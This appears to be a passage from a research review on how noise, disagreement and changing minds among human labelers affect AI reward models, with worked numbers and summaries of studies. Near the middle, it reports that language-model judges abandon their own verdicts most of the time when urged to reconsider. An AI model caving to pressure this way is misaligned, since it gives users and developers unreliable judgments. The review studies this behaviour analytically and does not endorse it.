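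Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Their proposal for future datasets avoids most of these problems. They suggest showing each labeler 5% to 8% of the items again, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labeling job would add only $250.

One recommendation is to have each labeler repeat at least 15 to 20 items. This many repeats can catch someone who answers at random, but can't rank the other labelers precisely. For example, a labeler who matches 16 of 20 earlier answers has an observed self-agreement of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%.

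### When does a changed label reflect learning?

A labeler who changes an answer may also have become better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) looked for this among 25 labelers, who were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. The labelers read dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager and identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, that person was using. Each labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

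The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their version counts two sets of labels that partly overlap as partial agreement.

| | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others, first round | Agreement with others, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Non-experts | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
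| Everyone | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

People agreed with their own earlier labels more than with other people's, which suggests that some of the differences between them are lasting. But they still kept only about 65% of their original labels for a typical technique. They kept 75% of their "flattery" labels but only 41% of their "liking" labels, probably because flattery is easier to point to in a text.

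Some of the changes look like learning. The use of "liking" fell by 25%, while the use of "labeling", a more specific technique, rose by 46%. Pure noise should move labels between techniques about equally in both directions. Experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, 3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3. Labelers worked faster and felt more certain the second time, but neither change shows that they became more accurate.

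Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the later labels were better for training AI models. With 30 example dialogues, a language model's answers had an average overlap with the test labels of 0.536 when the examples used the later labels and 0.521 when they used the earlier ones. However, the same people produced all of these labels. After the first round, they attended a session to clear up misunderstandings, then produced the test labels before the second round. The later labels may therefore match the test labels better because the group had settled on shared habits, whether or not those habits were correct.

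Some labels are more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI replies on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, whereas random ratings would be that close only 52% of the time. Yet different people agreed only modestly on how similar the replies were in meaning, with an alpha of 0.33. These people rated similarity rather than preference, but the result shows that low agreement between labelers does not necessarily mean that each labeler is inconsistent.

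Two rounds of labels are not enough to show that a labeler changed her answers because she learned something. A third round would help, because a labeler who has learned should keep most of her new answers, while one who answers at random should change them again. But lasting changes are not necessarily improvements, as the rules of thumb in Spicer and colleagues' experiment showed.

The same doubt applies to the people in the kidney experiment who came to rely on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have worked out what mattered most to them, or may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest. For training, the later answers are better if people were learning, and the earlier ones are better if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. But reasons will not settle every case, because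 the five labelers Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed could not fully explain some of the changes they had noticed in their own answers.

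## What does disagreement between labelers show, and what does a model learn from it?

Each labeler usually judges a pair of responses only once, so we can't tell from the labels whether people disagree because of carelessness or because they have different preferences. A reward model trained on such labels learns roughly how often people choose each response, but not why they choose it.

### Two groups with the same agreement rate

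Suppose that many labelers compare the same two responses, A and B, and that two labelers picked at random agree 63% of the time. The group could be uniform, with every labeler picking A with probability 0.755. It could also be divided, with 92.5% of labelers picking A with probability 0.8 and the other 7.5%, who prefer B, picking A with probability 0.2.

| | Uniform group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
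| Share of all labels that favour A | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Agreement between two labelers | 63% | 63% |
| Self-agreement on a repeat | 63% | 68% |

In the divided group, the overall share for A is 0.925 × 0.8 + 0.075 × 0.2, or 0.755. Two labelers picked at random therefore agree with probability 0.755² + 0.245², or about 0.63, in both groups. Asking more people once each would not distinguish the groups, because each new label is equally likely to favour A in either one.

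Asking labelers the same question twice gives different results in the two groups, because a labeler in the divided group who prefers B today still prefers B next week. Each labeler in that group chooses the response she prefers 80% of the time, so she gives the same answer twice 68% of the time. In the uniform group, a labeler agrees with herself no more often than with a colleague.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result. One anonymous label from each labeler reveals the overall share for A but not how much of the disagreement is lasting. Repeat labels from the same labelers do reveal it, because self-agreement exceeds inter-labeler agreement by twice the variance, across labelers, in the probability of picking A. In the divided group that variance is 0.025, so the gap is 5 percentage points. The same 63% inter-labeler agreement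 could also come from a group in which 75.5% of people always pick A and 24.5% always pick B. Self-agreement would then be 100%.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they rest on the strong assumptions that labelers answer the repeat independently of their first answer and that nobody changes their mind in between. If people in the uniform group remembered enough of their answers to raise their self-agreement to 68%, they would look exactly like the divided group. The gap is also so small that, even if the developers knew the inter-labeler agreement exactly, they would need about 700 repeated judgments for an 80% chance of detecting it.

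A third possibility is that labelers think the responses are equally good but have to pick one. If half of all labels favour A, the group may consist of two firm camps, people who waver, or people who don't care. Repeating the question would identify the firm camps, but only a "no preference" option would separate wavering from indifference. Saravanan and colleagues recommend averaging out the noise if there is little lasting disagreement, personalizing the model if there is a lot, and asking for more information if many people have no preference.

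They tested this rule only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for every comparison, plus repeats and labels that allowed abstention. Real datasets often have fewer than six labels per comparison, so developers would have to pool similar comparisons and assume that each divides people in about the same way.

### What do labelers disagree about?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives an early figure for labeler disagreement. The company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. This is not the agreement rate between two crowdworkers, and without repeated judgments from the same people, it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was noise. If every comparison had a right answer and all the disagreement came from independent errors, made equally often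 by both groups, each group would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because it expected diverse data to be valuable. It chose its regular workers by the quality of their conversations, not by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. We can infer little from the figure about datasets whose labelers follow detailed instructions.

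In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why labelers disagree, using two datasets with several labels per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside cases where people had at most a slight preference, they found that labelers favoured different responses in 39% of the MultiPref comparisons and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. They then read samples of these comparisons and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per comparison.

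| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not labeling errors. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and so found only differences that could have divided people. Labelers may disagree about a long answer and a short one because they have different tastes in length, or because none of them has a strong preference and their choices vary from one occasion to the next. To tell these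 apart, researchers would need to have the same labelers compare the same answers again.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups of labelers. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each MultiPref comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found 2,885 cases in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. In 9.2% of those, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. Chance can produce such contradictions even when experts and crowdworkers don't differ in their preferences. If all four labelers independently picked A with probability 0.755, two unanimous pairs would contradict each other about 17% of the time.

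Some disagreements may arise because labelers have to pick a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, many of which were about religion, language or ethnic politics. For 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Forcing them to choose one response would have hidden this agreement.

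Chua and colleagues interpret the extra responses as valid under different cultural or practical points of view. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

The 79% is weaker evidence for this interpretation than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the alternatives made sense to them. Participants could also accept two responses and still prefer one, so the study doesn't show that a forced choice would have been arbitrary.

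### Errors, interpretations and values

The right remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement, and repeats identify only some of the causes.

| Cause | Answer on a repeat | Further check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes | Easy comparisons with an obvious winner | More labels or more careful labelers |
| No preference | Often changes | A "no preference" option | Record a tie |
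| Mistaken belief | Usually the same | Fact-checking | Correct the label |
| Different reading of the criterion | Usually the same | A clearer definition | Rewrite the instructions |
| Different values or tastes | Usually the same | Disagreement survives clear instructions | Model the groups, ask the user, or decide whose view counts |

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) provides some evidence linking indecision to disagreement. Labelers who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, while those who reread the text were more likely to agree. These are correlations, and a difficult comparison could cause both the back-and-forth and the disagreement.

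Collecting more votes does not correct a mistake that many labelers share. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, presumably because few of them clicked the links. Labelers who don't check the links would make the same wrong choice as one another, and would make it again if asked again.

Different readings of the instructions are hard to distinguish from different values, because both can produce steady disagreement. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labelers about how they apply the criteria, or using statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups. A simpler experiment would be to ask labelers separately which response is more informative and which is more comforting. If they agree on both questions, they originally disagreed about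 the meaning or importance of "helpful", not about the qualities of the responses.

Labelers may still disagree because their values conflict. Two people can agree that one response is more informative and the other more comforting, yet differ on which they want from an assistant. Better instructions can get both to apply the developer's standard, but their labels then reflect the developer's preferences instead of their own.

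### What a reward model learns from inconsistent choices

The usual formula for turning reward scores into choice probabilities is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels favours A over B, and that the reward model scores A higher by $d$. The model then predicts that people choose A with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Training adjusts the scores to minimize

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

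The slope of this expression with respect to $d$ is $q - p$, so the minimum is where the predicted probability equals the observed share. Solving for the gap in scores gives

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the log-odds of choosing A. A 60% share gives a gap of 0.41, and a 90% share gives a gap of 2.20.

Inconsistent choices can help a reward model learn how strong a preference is. If people pick the response they prefer 60% of the time on one pair and 90% on another, the model can learn that the second preference is stronger. If everyone always picked the response they liked even slightly better, both shares would be 100% and the comparisons would not show the difference in strength.

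The uniform and divided groups from the earlier example both produce a gap of 1.13, because the share for A is 75.5% in each. In the divided group, the majority's choices alone would give a gap of 1.39 and the minority's a gap of −1.39, so the model's score represents neither. Two equally large camps with firm opposite views would produce a gap of zero, the same as a group of people who don't care.

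This derivation assumes that the model can match every choice probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can do so, training finds the closest available fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. With enough data, the model recovers the true probabilities only if they follow the Bradley–Terry pattern.

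In practice, a reward model sees few labels for any pair and has to generalize from similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that their Bradley–Terry models favoured one response about as strongly when labelers were divided as when they agreed. The size of the score gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying divided pairs. Developers often make this worse by keeping only the majority verdict, which gives a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one the same label. But training on every label did not fix this. The models had presumably learned which features people usually like, such as more detail, without learning when people disagree about them.

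### Careless labels and the size of the reward

Carelessness adds inconsistency that has nothing to do with how strongly people prefer a response. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe it as a second step, in which some labels flip after the labeler has formed a preference. If the labeler would choose A with probability $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips, the observed probability is

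$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

The following table shows what happens if 10% of labels flip.

| True probability | True log-odds | Observed probability | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 2.11 |

The more popular response stays ahead in every row, as it will whenever fewer than half of the labels flip. But the strongest preferences shrink the most. The true gap in the last row is more than twice the gap in the row above, while the observed gap is only about 1.4 times as large.

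Other kinds of noise preserve these proportions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labelers who become less sensitive to quality in general. Doubling this insensitivity halves every log-odds, so labelers who judged a pair correctly 90% of the time now do so 75% of the time. The model still learns the right order and the relative sizes of the differences in quality.

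Even if all rewards shrink by the same factor, the finished assistant can be affected. When developers train a language model to earn higher rewards, they usually penalize it for moving too far from its starting point. If every reward is half as large and the penalty stays the same, the language model will change less. The developers can compensate by halving the penalty if they know how much the rewards have shrunk.

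More data also helps against this kind of noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

### Why uneven errors do more harm

Errors do more harm when their rate depends on what the labeler is reading. Suppose people prefer a clear explanation to a confusing one 80% of the time when both are short, and 90% of the time when both are long. If labelers make no careless errors on the short pair but flip 30% of their answers on the long one, the observed shares are 80% and 66%. A reward model trained on these labels would learn that clarity matters less in long texts, although people actually care about it more there.

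Errors that favour one kind of response can change which response most labels favour. Suppose labelers prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time when they read both. If in a fifth of cases they click on whichever answer looks longer without reading either, they will choose the shorter one only 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the time. The model will learn that the longer answer is slightly better, and it may also favour longer answers on other subjects. Collecting ten times as many labels would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

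A habit of clicking on the left-hand response does less harm if the software randomizes the positions, because the careless clicks then fall equally on both responses and only shrink the gap between them. Developers can't randomize length in the same way, because it is part of the response.

### What happens when someone swaps the choices?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested human labelers and reward models by swapping choices. In the human experiment, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After ten of these comparisons, a new page presented a response as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why they chose it. On four of the ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected.

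People explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went unnoticed (95% interval: 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate.

| Explanation given after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the response was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
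| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

"Unnoticed" here means only that the person didn't object. The 69 explanations in the second row fit the original choice, so those people may have remembered their reasons and hardly looked at the new page. The 42 in the third row are the clearest cases of people defending a choice they had not made. Language models initially sorted these explanations, so the less obvious categories are somewhat uncertain.

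The swaps are also not a retest, because participants never judged the same pair again. Someone who overlooks a substitution because she trusts the website or has forgotten the exact text may still choose the same response if she sees both side by side a week later, while someone who catches every swap may change her mind by then. So 91% is not the share of unstable labels, and Wu lists retests as future work. In ordinary labeling, the database would keep the original choice anyway.

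The experiment is more relevant to procedures that ask labelers to explain their choices. A fluent explanation does not prove that a person had that reason when choosing, or even that they chose the response they are defending. Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, but this is agreement between different people, so it is as ambiguous as any other such figure.

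Wu then tried something similar on 15 language models that could replace human labelers. After each model had chosen a response, Wu told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead told the models their real choice but urged them to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Using AI judges instead of people would therefore replace the current elicitation problems with different ones.

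### Half the reward margin, almost the same accuracy

In the last part of the study, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it for a model with 2 billion.

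Accuracy, the share of test comparisons on which the model favours the same response as the human label, hardly moved. These are the results for the small model:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's favourite changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | Not given |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry model should produce much of what Wu presents as a hidden failure, because random reversals make every preference look weaker. For preferences that are close to even, reversing a share $\varepsilon$ of labels multiplies the log-odds by about $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so reversing 25% would halve the margin. One of Wu's two results shows a larger reduction than this, and the other a smaller one. Accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks higher, and random reversals below 50% do not change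 which response is more popular.

Reversed labels can still change a model's choices when its accuracy barely falls. Reversing 10% of the labels changed which response the small model preferred in 11% of the test pairs, but lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with some moving towards the human label and others away from it. The model also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

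To see whether the damage would affect an assistant's answers, Wu generated 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. A model trained with half of its labels reversed did no better than random choice, although its own score for the winner kept rising as it chose from more candidates. Both results were to be expected, because reversing half of the labels leaves no information in them, and the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of two, even if the numbers are random. The reward model trained on the original labels judged the chosen responses, so the test measured agreement with that model rather than with what people want.

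The effect depended on which labels were reversed, as well as how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same number of reversals were random. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed its choice on 23%. This supports the concern about uneven errors, since people are least consistent on close comparisons, though it is surprising that reversing the clearest labels had so little effect. Wu suggests that models learn more from close pairs, but two models and one dataset are not enough to establish that. The test was also much harsher than ordinary indecision, because it reversed every close label, while an undecided labeler would probably choose at random and reverse only about half.

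Other research suggests that even modest noise can hurt a model's performance. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels reduced the trained model's win rate against a competitor by 30%. Robustness to noise seems to depend on the training method and on what researchers measure, so a developer can't infer it from good accuracy alone.

### Can repeats, weights or better training fix the problem?

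Asking labelers the same question more than once is mainly useful for finding out what kind of disagreement a dataset contains. If the disagreement is mostly noise, a developer can spend the rest of the budget on new comparisons. If labelers match their own earlier answers much more reliably than they match one another's, more labels from the same mixture of people will only give a more precise estimate of the group's average preference.

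Weighting labelers by their agreement with others is risky. In the divided group, a member of the majority agrees with a randomly chosen labeler 65% of the time, and a member of the minority only 35% of the time. Such weighting would leave the minority with almost no influence, even though both sides repeat their own answers equally consistently. Weighting by self-agreement avoids this, but it favors people who consistently apply the wrong criterion and can give less weight to those who happened to receive difficult comparisons.

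Another option is to weight each label by how strongly the person preferred the chosen response. This should reduce the influence of near-ties, but *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the labels alone can't show whether a strong rating means that one response is much better or only that the difference is large compared with the noise in that comparison.

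Noise-robust training is meant to undo the flips mathematically. If a developer knows that 10% of labels flip at random and sees A chosen 82% of the time, she can calculate that the true share is 90%. But she can't determine the flip rate from the labels alone. If nobody was careless and people chose A 82% of the time, the same correction would exaggerate their preference.

Xu and colleagues improve on a single flip rate by estimating one for each comparison, using features such as the length of the responses and how confidently the model tells them apart. If the estimated chance of a flip exceeds 50%, their method can train the model to prefer the response the labeler rejected. This is sensible if the label is a mistake, but worrying if the labeler simply disagrees with what the model has learned so far.

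In the divided group, a 7.5% minority prefers B as strongly as the majority prefers A. With single labels, this group looks identical to one in which everyone prefers A with probability 0.8 and 7.5% of the labels flip by accident. A perfect correction for those supposed accidents would raise the share for A from 75.5% to 80%, and so remove the minority's preference from the data.

Filtering has the same weakness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar examples. The paper also reports that an automatic error detector flagged 39% of the examples in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in another human-labeled one, but fewer than 4% in a third. Slips are unlikely to account for nearly half of the labels in any of these datasets. A detector that looks for unexpected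 labels will flag close calls and unpopular tastes as well as errors.

Some methods try to remove noise without removing minority views. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about labelers' backgrounds to discount erratic labels while keeping disagreements that follow group lines. On simulated data, the model recovered the right answers better than traditional methods of combining labels. But it needs data on the relevant backgrounds, and a preference for short answers may not follow age, nationality or any other recorded characteristic.

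Developers can also look for groups in the labels without having anyone repeat an exact comparison. Someone who chooses the shorter response in 45 of 50 comparisons probably has a lasting taste for brevity, or at least a lasting habit. This works only if the dataset records who gave each label, which is why Jha recommends keeping individual labels instead of just the majority verdict. It also requires enough labels from each person. In the kidney-allocation experiments, personal models were much worse at predicting the choices of inconsistent people.

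Zhang and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people are likely to disagree. Their best version for MultiPref predicted individual choices as accurately as a standard model. Given one pair of responses that divided labelers and one that didn't, it rated the first as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is an improvement, but it would miss many disputes. The range also can't distinguish people who firmly disagree from people who are each unsure, because the model learned it from single judgments.

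Even with a perfect model of each group's preferences, a developer would still have to decide which response the assistant should give. If labelers disagree about length or format, the assistant can adapt to each user or ask what they want. But if they disagree about whether to help with a dangerous request, the developer has to choose a policy that some labelers will reject.

Asking the user for clarification may also count against an assistant. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades the answers. In six cases, the request was ambiguous and one of the assistants asked for clarification. That assistant lost in five of them. A developer who responds to disagreement by training an assistant to ask questions may therefore have to change the evaluation too.

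## Is the most stable source the best guide to lasting objectives?

Suppose a pension fund asks a new member once about her attitude to risk, then invests her savings accordingly for thirty years. If she would have answered differently a week later for no particular reason, her retirement depends on which day the fund asked. Relying on the most stable source of information about preferences makes this less likely.

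By this argument, the fund should use a self-rating instead of a lottery task, because self-ratings were more than twice as reliable in Bagaïni and colleagues' panels. But reports of smoking were even more reliable, and many smokers say they want to stop. If an assistant treated these smokers' most repeatable behaviour as their goal, it would help them keep smoking.

### When more use means less benefit

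People can also repeat unwanted behaviour without being addicted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. If she had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right.

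Kleinberg and colleagues model someone browsing posts or videos online as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next with probability $p$, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value of $v$ from each item until she has had enough. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Each item also takes time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. If she visits the site, the expected number of items she sees, $T$, and her expected net benefit, $S$, are

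$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted to see and the second covers those she sees only because she can't stop. She stays away if $S$ is negative. The following table shows what happens when $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$.

| Moreishness | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
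| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stays away | 0 |

If a platform can change only the moreishness of its content and tries to maximize viewing, it will end up at 15 items, where the user gains nothing. If it goes any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that whenever only moreishness varies, maximum engagement leaves the user with zero benefit.

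The length of her visits would not reveal the problem, because a platform with no moreish content could also reach 15 items by raising $q$ to 0.933, which would give her a benefit of 7.5. A retest would show the same average of 15 items in both cases.

Moreish content is not always harmful, since what appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. If the value of each item in the example rises by 0.4 times its moreishness, the user's net benefit peaks at 6 when moreishness is 0.5, compared with 5 when the content is not moreish at all. But maximizing engagement would still raise moreishness to about 0.9 and reduce her net benefit to zero.

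The model shows that engagement can mislead even a platform that wants only to help its users, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self is right. Someone who says she wastes her evenings on videos may enjoy them more than she likes to admit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results fit the model but don't establish that people have two such selves.

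### Engagement and what Twitter users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement on Twitter with what users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to, share or linger on a tweet. For 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

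Overall, people rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were much angrier. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. Engagement therefore seems to be a poor guide to which political posts people want, but not to which posts they want in general.

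Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed did, but about as much towards the other side. A feed based on stated preferences could therefore reinforce people's existing views, although civil tweets from the other side may have been rare among the roughly twenty available.

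*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found less sign of this problem among young adults. The feeds they put together did not noticeably reduce their exposure to opposing political views. These feeds also had less in common with an engagement-maximizing feed than randomly generated feeds did.

How people express their wants also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of people preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. When the feed was based on a structured manual method instead, 33% preferred it and 28% preferred the baseline. So a platform that finds little benefit from asking people what they want may have used a poor method of asking.

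Milli and colleagues measured people's stated preferences at only one point in time, so their results can't show whether these preferences are more stable than clicks. Even if clicks were more stable, an angry political feed that holds people's attention every day would still not be the feed they say they want.

### What do self-reports and paid tasks predict?

Stated preferences can also be stable for a bad reason, because people may just be repeating a self-image. If self-ratings reflected nothing else, they should have little connection with what people do.

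In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) tested this with 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. Participants rated their willingness to take risks in general and with their finances, career and health. They also did four kinds of paid task, and one in five participants received the outcome of a randomly chosen task. The researchers compared these measures with seven behaviours. Five came from official records: savings, debts, self-employment, whether people had investments, and the share of their financial assets they had invested. The other two were self-reported: how well participants followed the COVID-19 advice on social distancing and on handwashing.

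The table shows the average difference in behaviour between people who score one standard deviation apart on each measure. Bokern and colleagues used duplicate measurements to correct for noise in three of the four tasks and all the ratings.

| Measure | Behaviours it was significantly related to | Having investments | Being self-employed | Social distancing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
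| General rating | 6 of 7 | +5 points | +8 points | −0.11 |
| Financial rating | 7 of 7 | +11 points | +9 points | −0.16 |
| Career rating | 6 of 7 | +2 points | +12 points | −0.07 |
| Health rating | 6 of 7 | +1 point | +6 points | −0.29 |
| Paid tasks | 1 to 3 of 7 | +1 to +2 points | +1 to +2 points | −0.06 to −0.14 |

The ratings did best at predicting behaviour in their own domain. About 30% of participants had investments, so a difference of 11 percentage points is substantial. The corrections make it unlikely that the tasks did worse only because they were noisier, but they slightly favour the ratings. People gave their two ratings in separate surveys but did both versions of each task in the same survey, so the corrections removed the effects of temporary moods from the ratings but not from the tasks.

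The tasks did best on social distancing, where two of them matched the general rating. They also did better among the 1,114 people who showed the clearest understanding of the instructions. In this group, a difference of one standard deviation on one lottery menu went with a 10-point difference in the chance of having investments, compared with 7 points for the general rating and 13 for the financial rating. The estimate for the menu is imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 18 points, but it suggests that lottery tasks can help predict financial decisions when people understand them well.

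However, the official records describe people's finances and jobs in January 2020, and the surveys took place that May and June, so these results don't show that the ratings predict future behaviour. Some people may have rated themselves as willing to take financial risks because they already owned shares. Their ratings would then be accurate summaries of the past, which is still better than a mere self-image.

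Mata and colleagues describe stronger evidence from studies that followed people over time. Self-reports of risk preference or related traits, and reports from people who knew the participants, predicted outcomes such as teenage pregnancy, drug use and financial security, even after researchers allowed for factors such as intelligence or social background. The reports from others are particularly helpful because they do not come from the participants' self-image. Mata and colleagues found no sign that behavioural tasks predict such outcomes better than self-reports, but they call the evidence scant.

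Some smaller studies found that neither kind of measure predicted much. Bokern and colleagues describe a British study of 661 people in which no measure was significantly related to more than two of eight behaviours. In a Dutch study of 1,122 people, none was related to any of six everyday behaviours. The advantage of self-reports may therefore not hold everywhere.

Even a perfect forecast of people's behaviour is not enough to decide what a lasting objective should be. A survey question that predicted exactly who would still be smoking in ten years would be very useful to a life insurer, but an assistant could not tell from it whether to help a smoker continue or stop. Predictive validity shows that people describe their behaviour accurately, not that they want to behave that way.

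### Which view should count when people change?

Some instability is a good sign. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways preferences can change: people learn new facts, reflect on their values, deliberately cultivate a taste, drift without noticing, or adapt to what is available to them. Someone who stops eating a food after learning that it makes her ill has a good reason to change, and an assistant should follow her new preference. Her reason would be much worse if she stopped wanting an education because nobody would let her have one.

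A third wave of measurements can help separate lasting change from noise, but it can't show whether the change was legitimate. A person who changed their mind after careful thought and a person who was manipulated may both give their new answer consistently from then on.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a fast-food meal. The assistant could follow any of several rules.

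| Rule | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her latest view | Orders the meal | Rewards the assistant for making her easier to please |
| Follow her earlier view | Refuses | Can hold her to a goal she has good reason to abandon |
| Average her views over time | Depends on the weights | Treats a real change as noise |
| Follow the view she would hold after reflection | Depends on what she would conclude | Nobody can observe this view directly |

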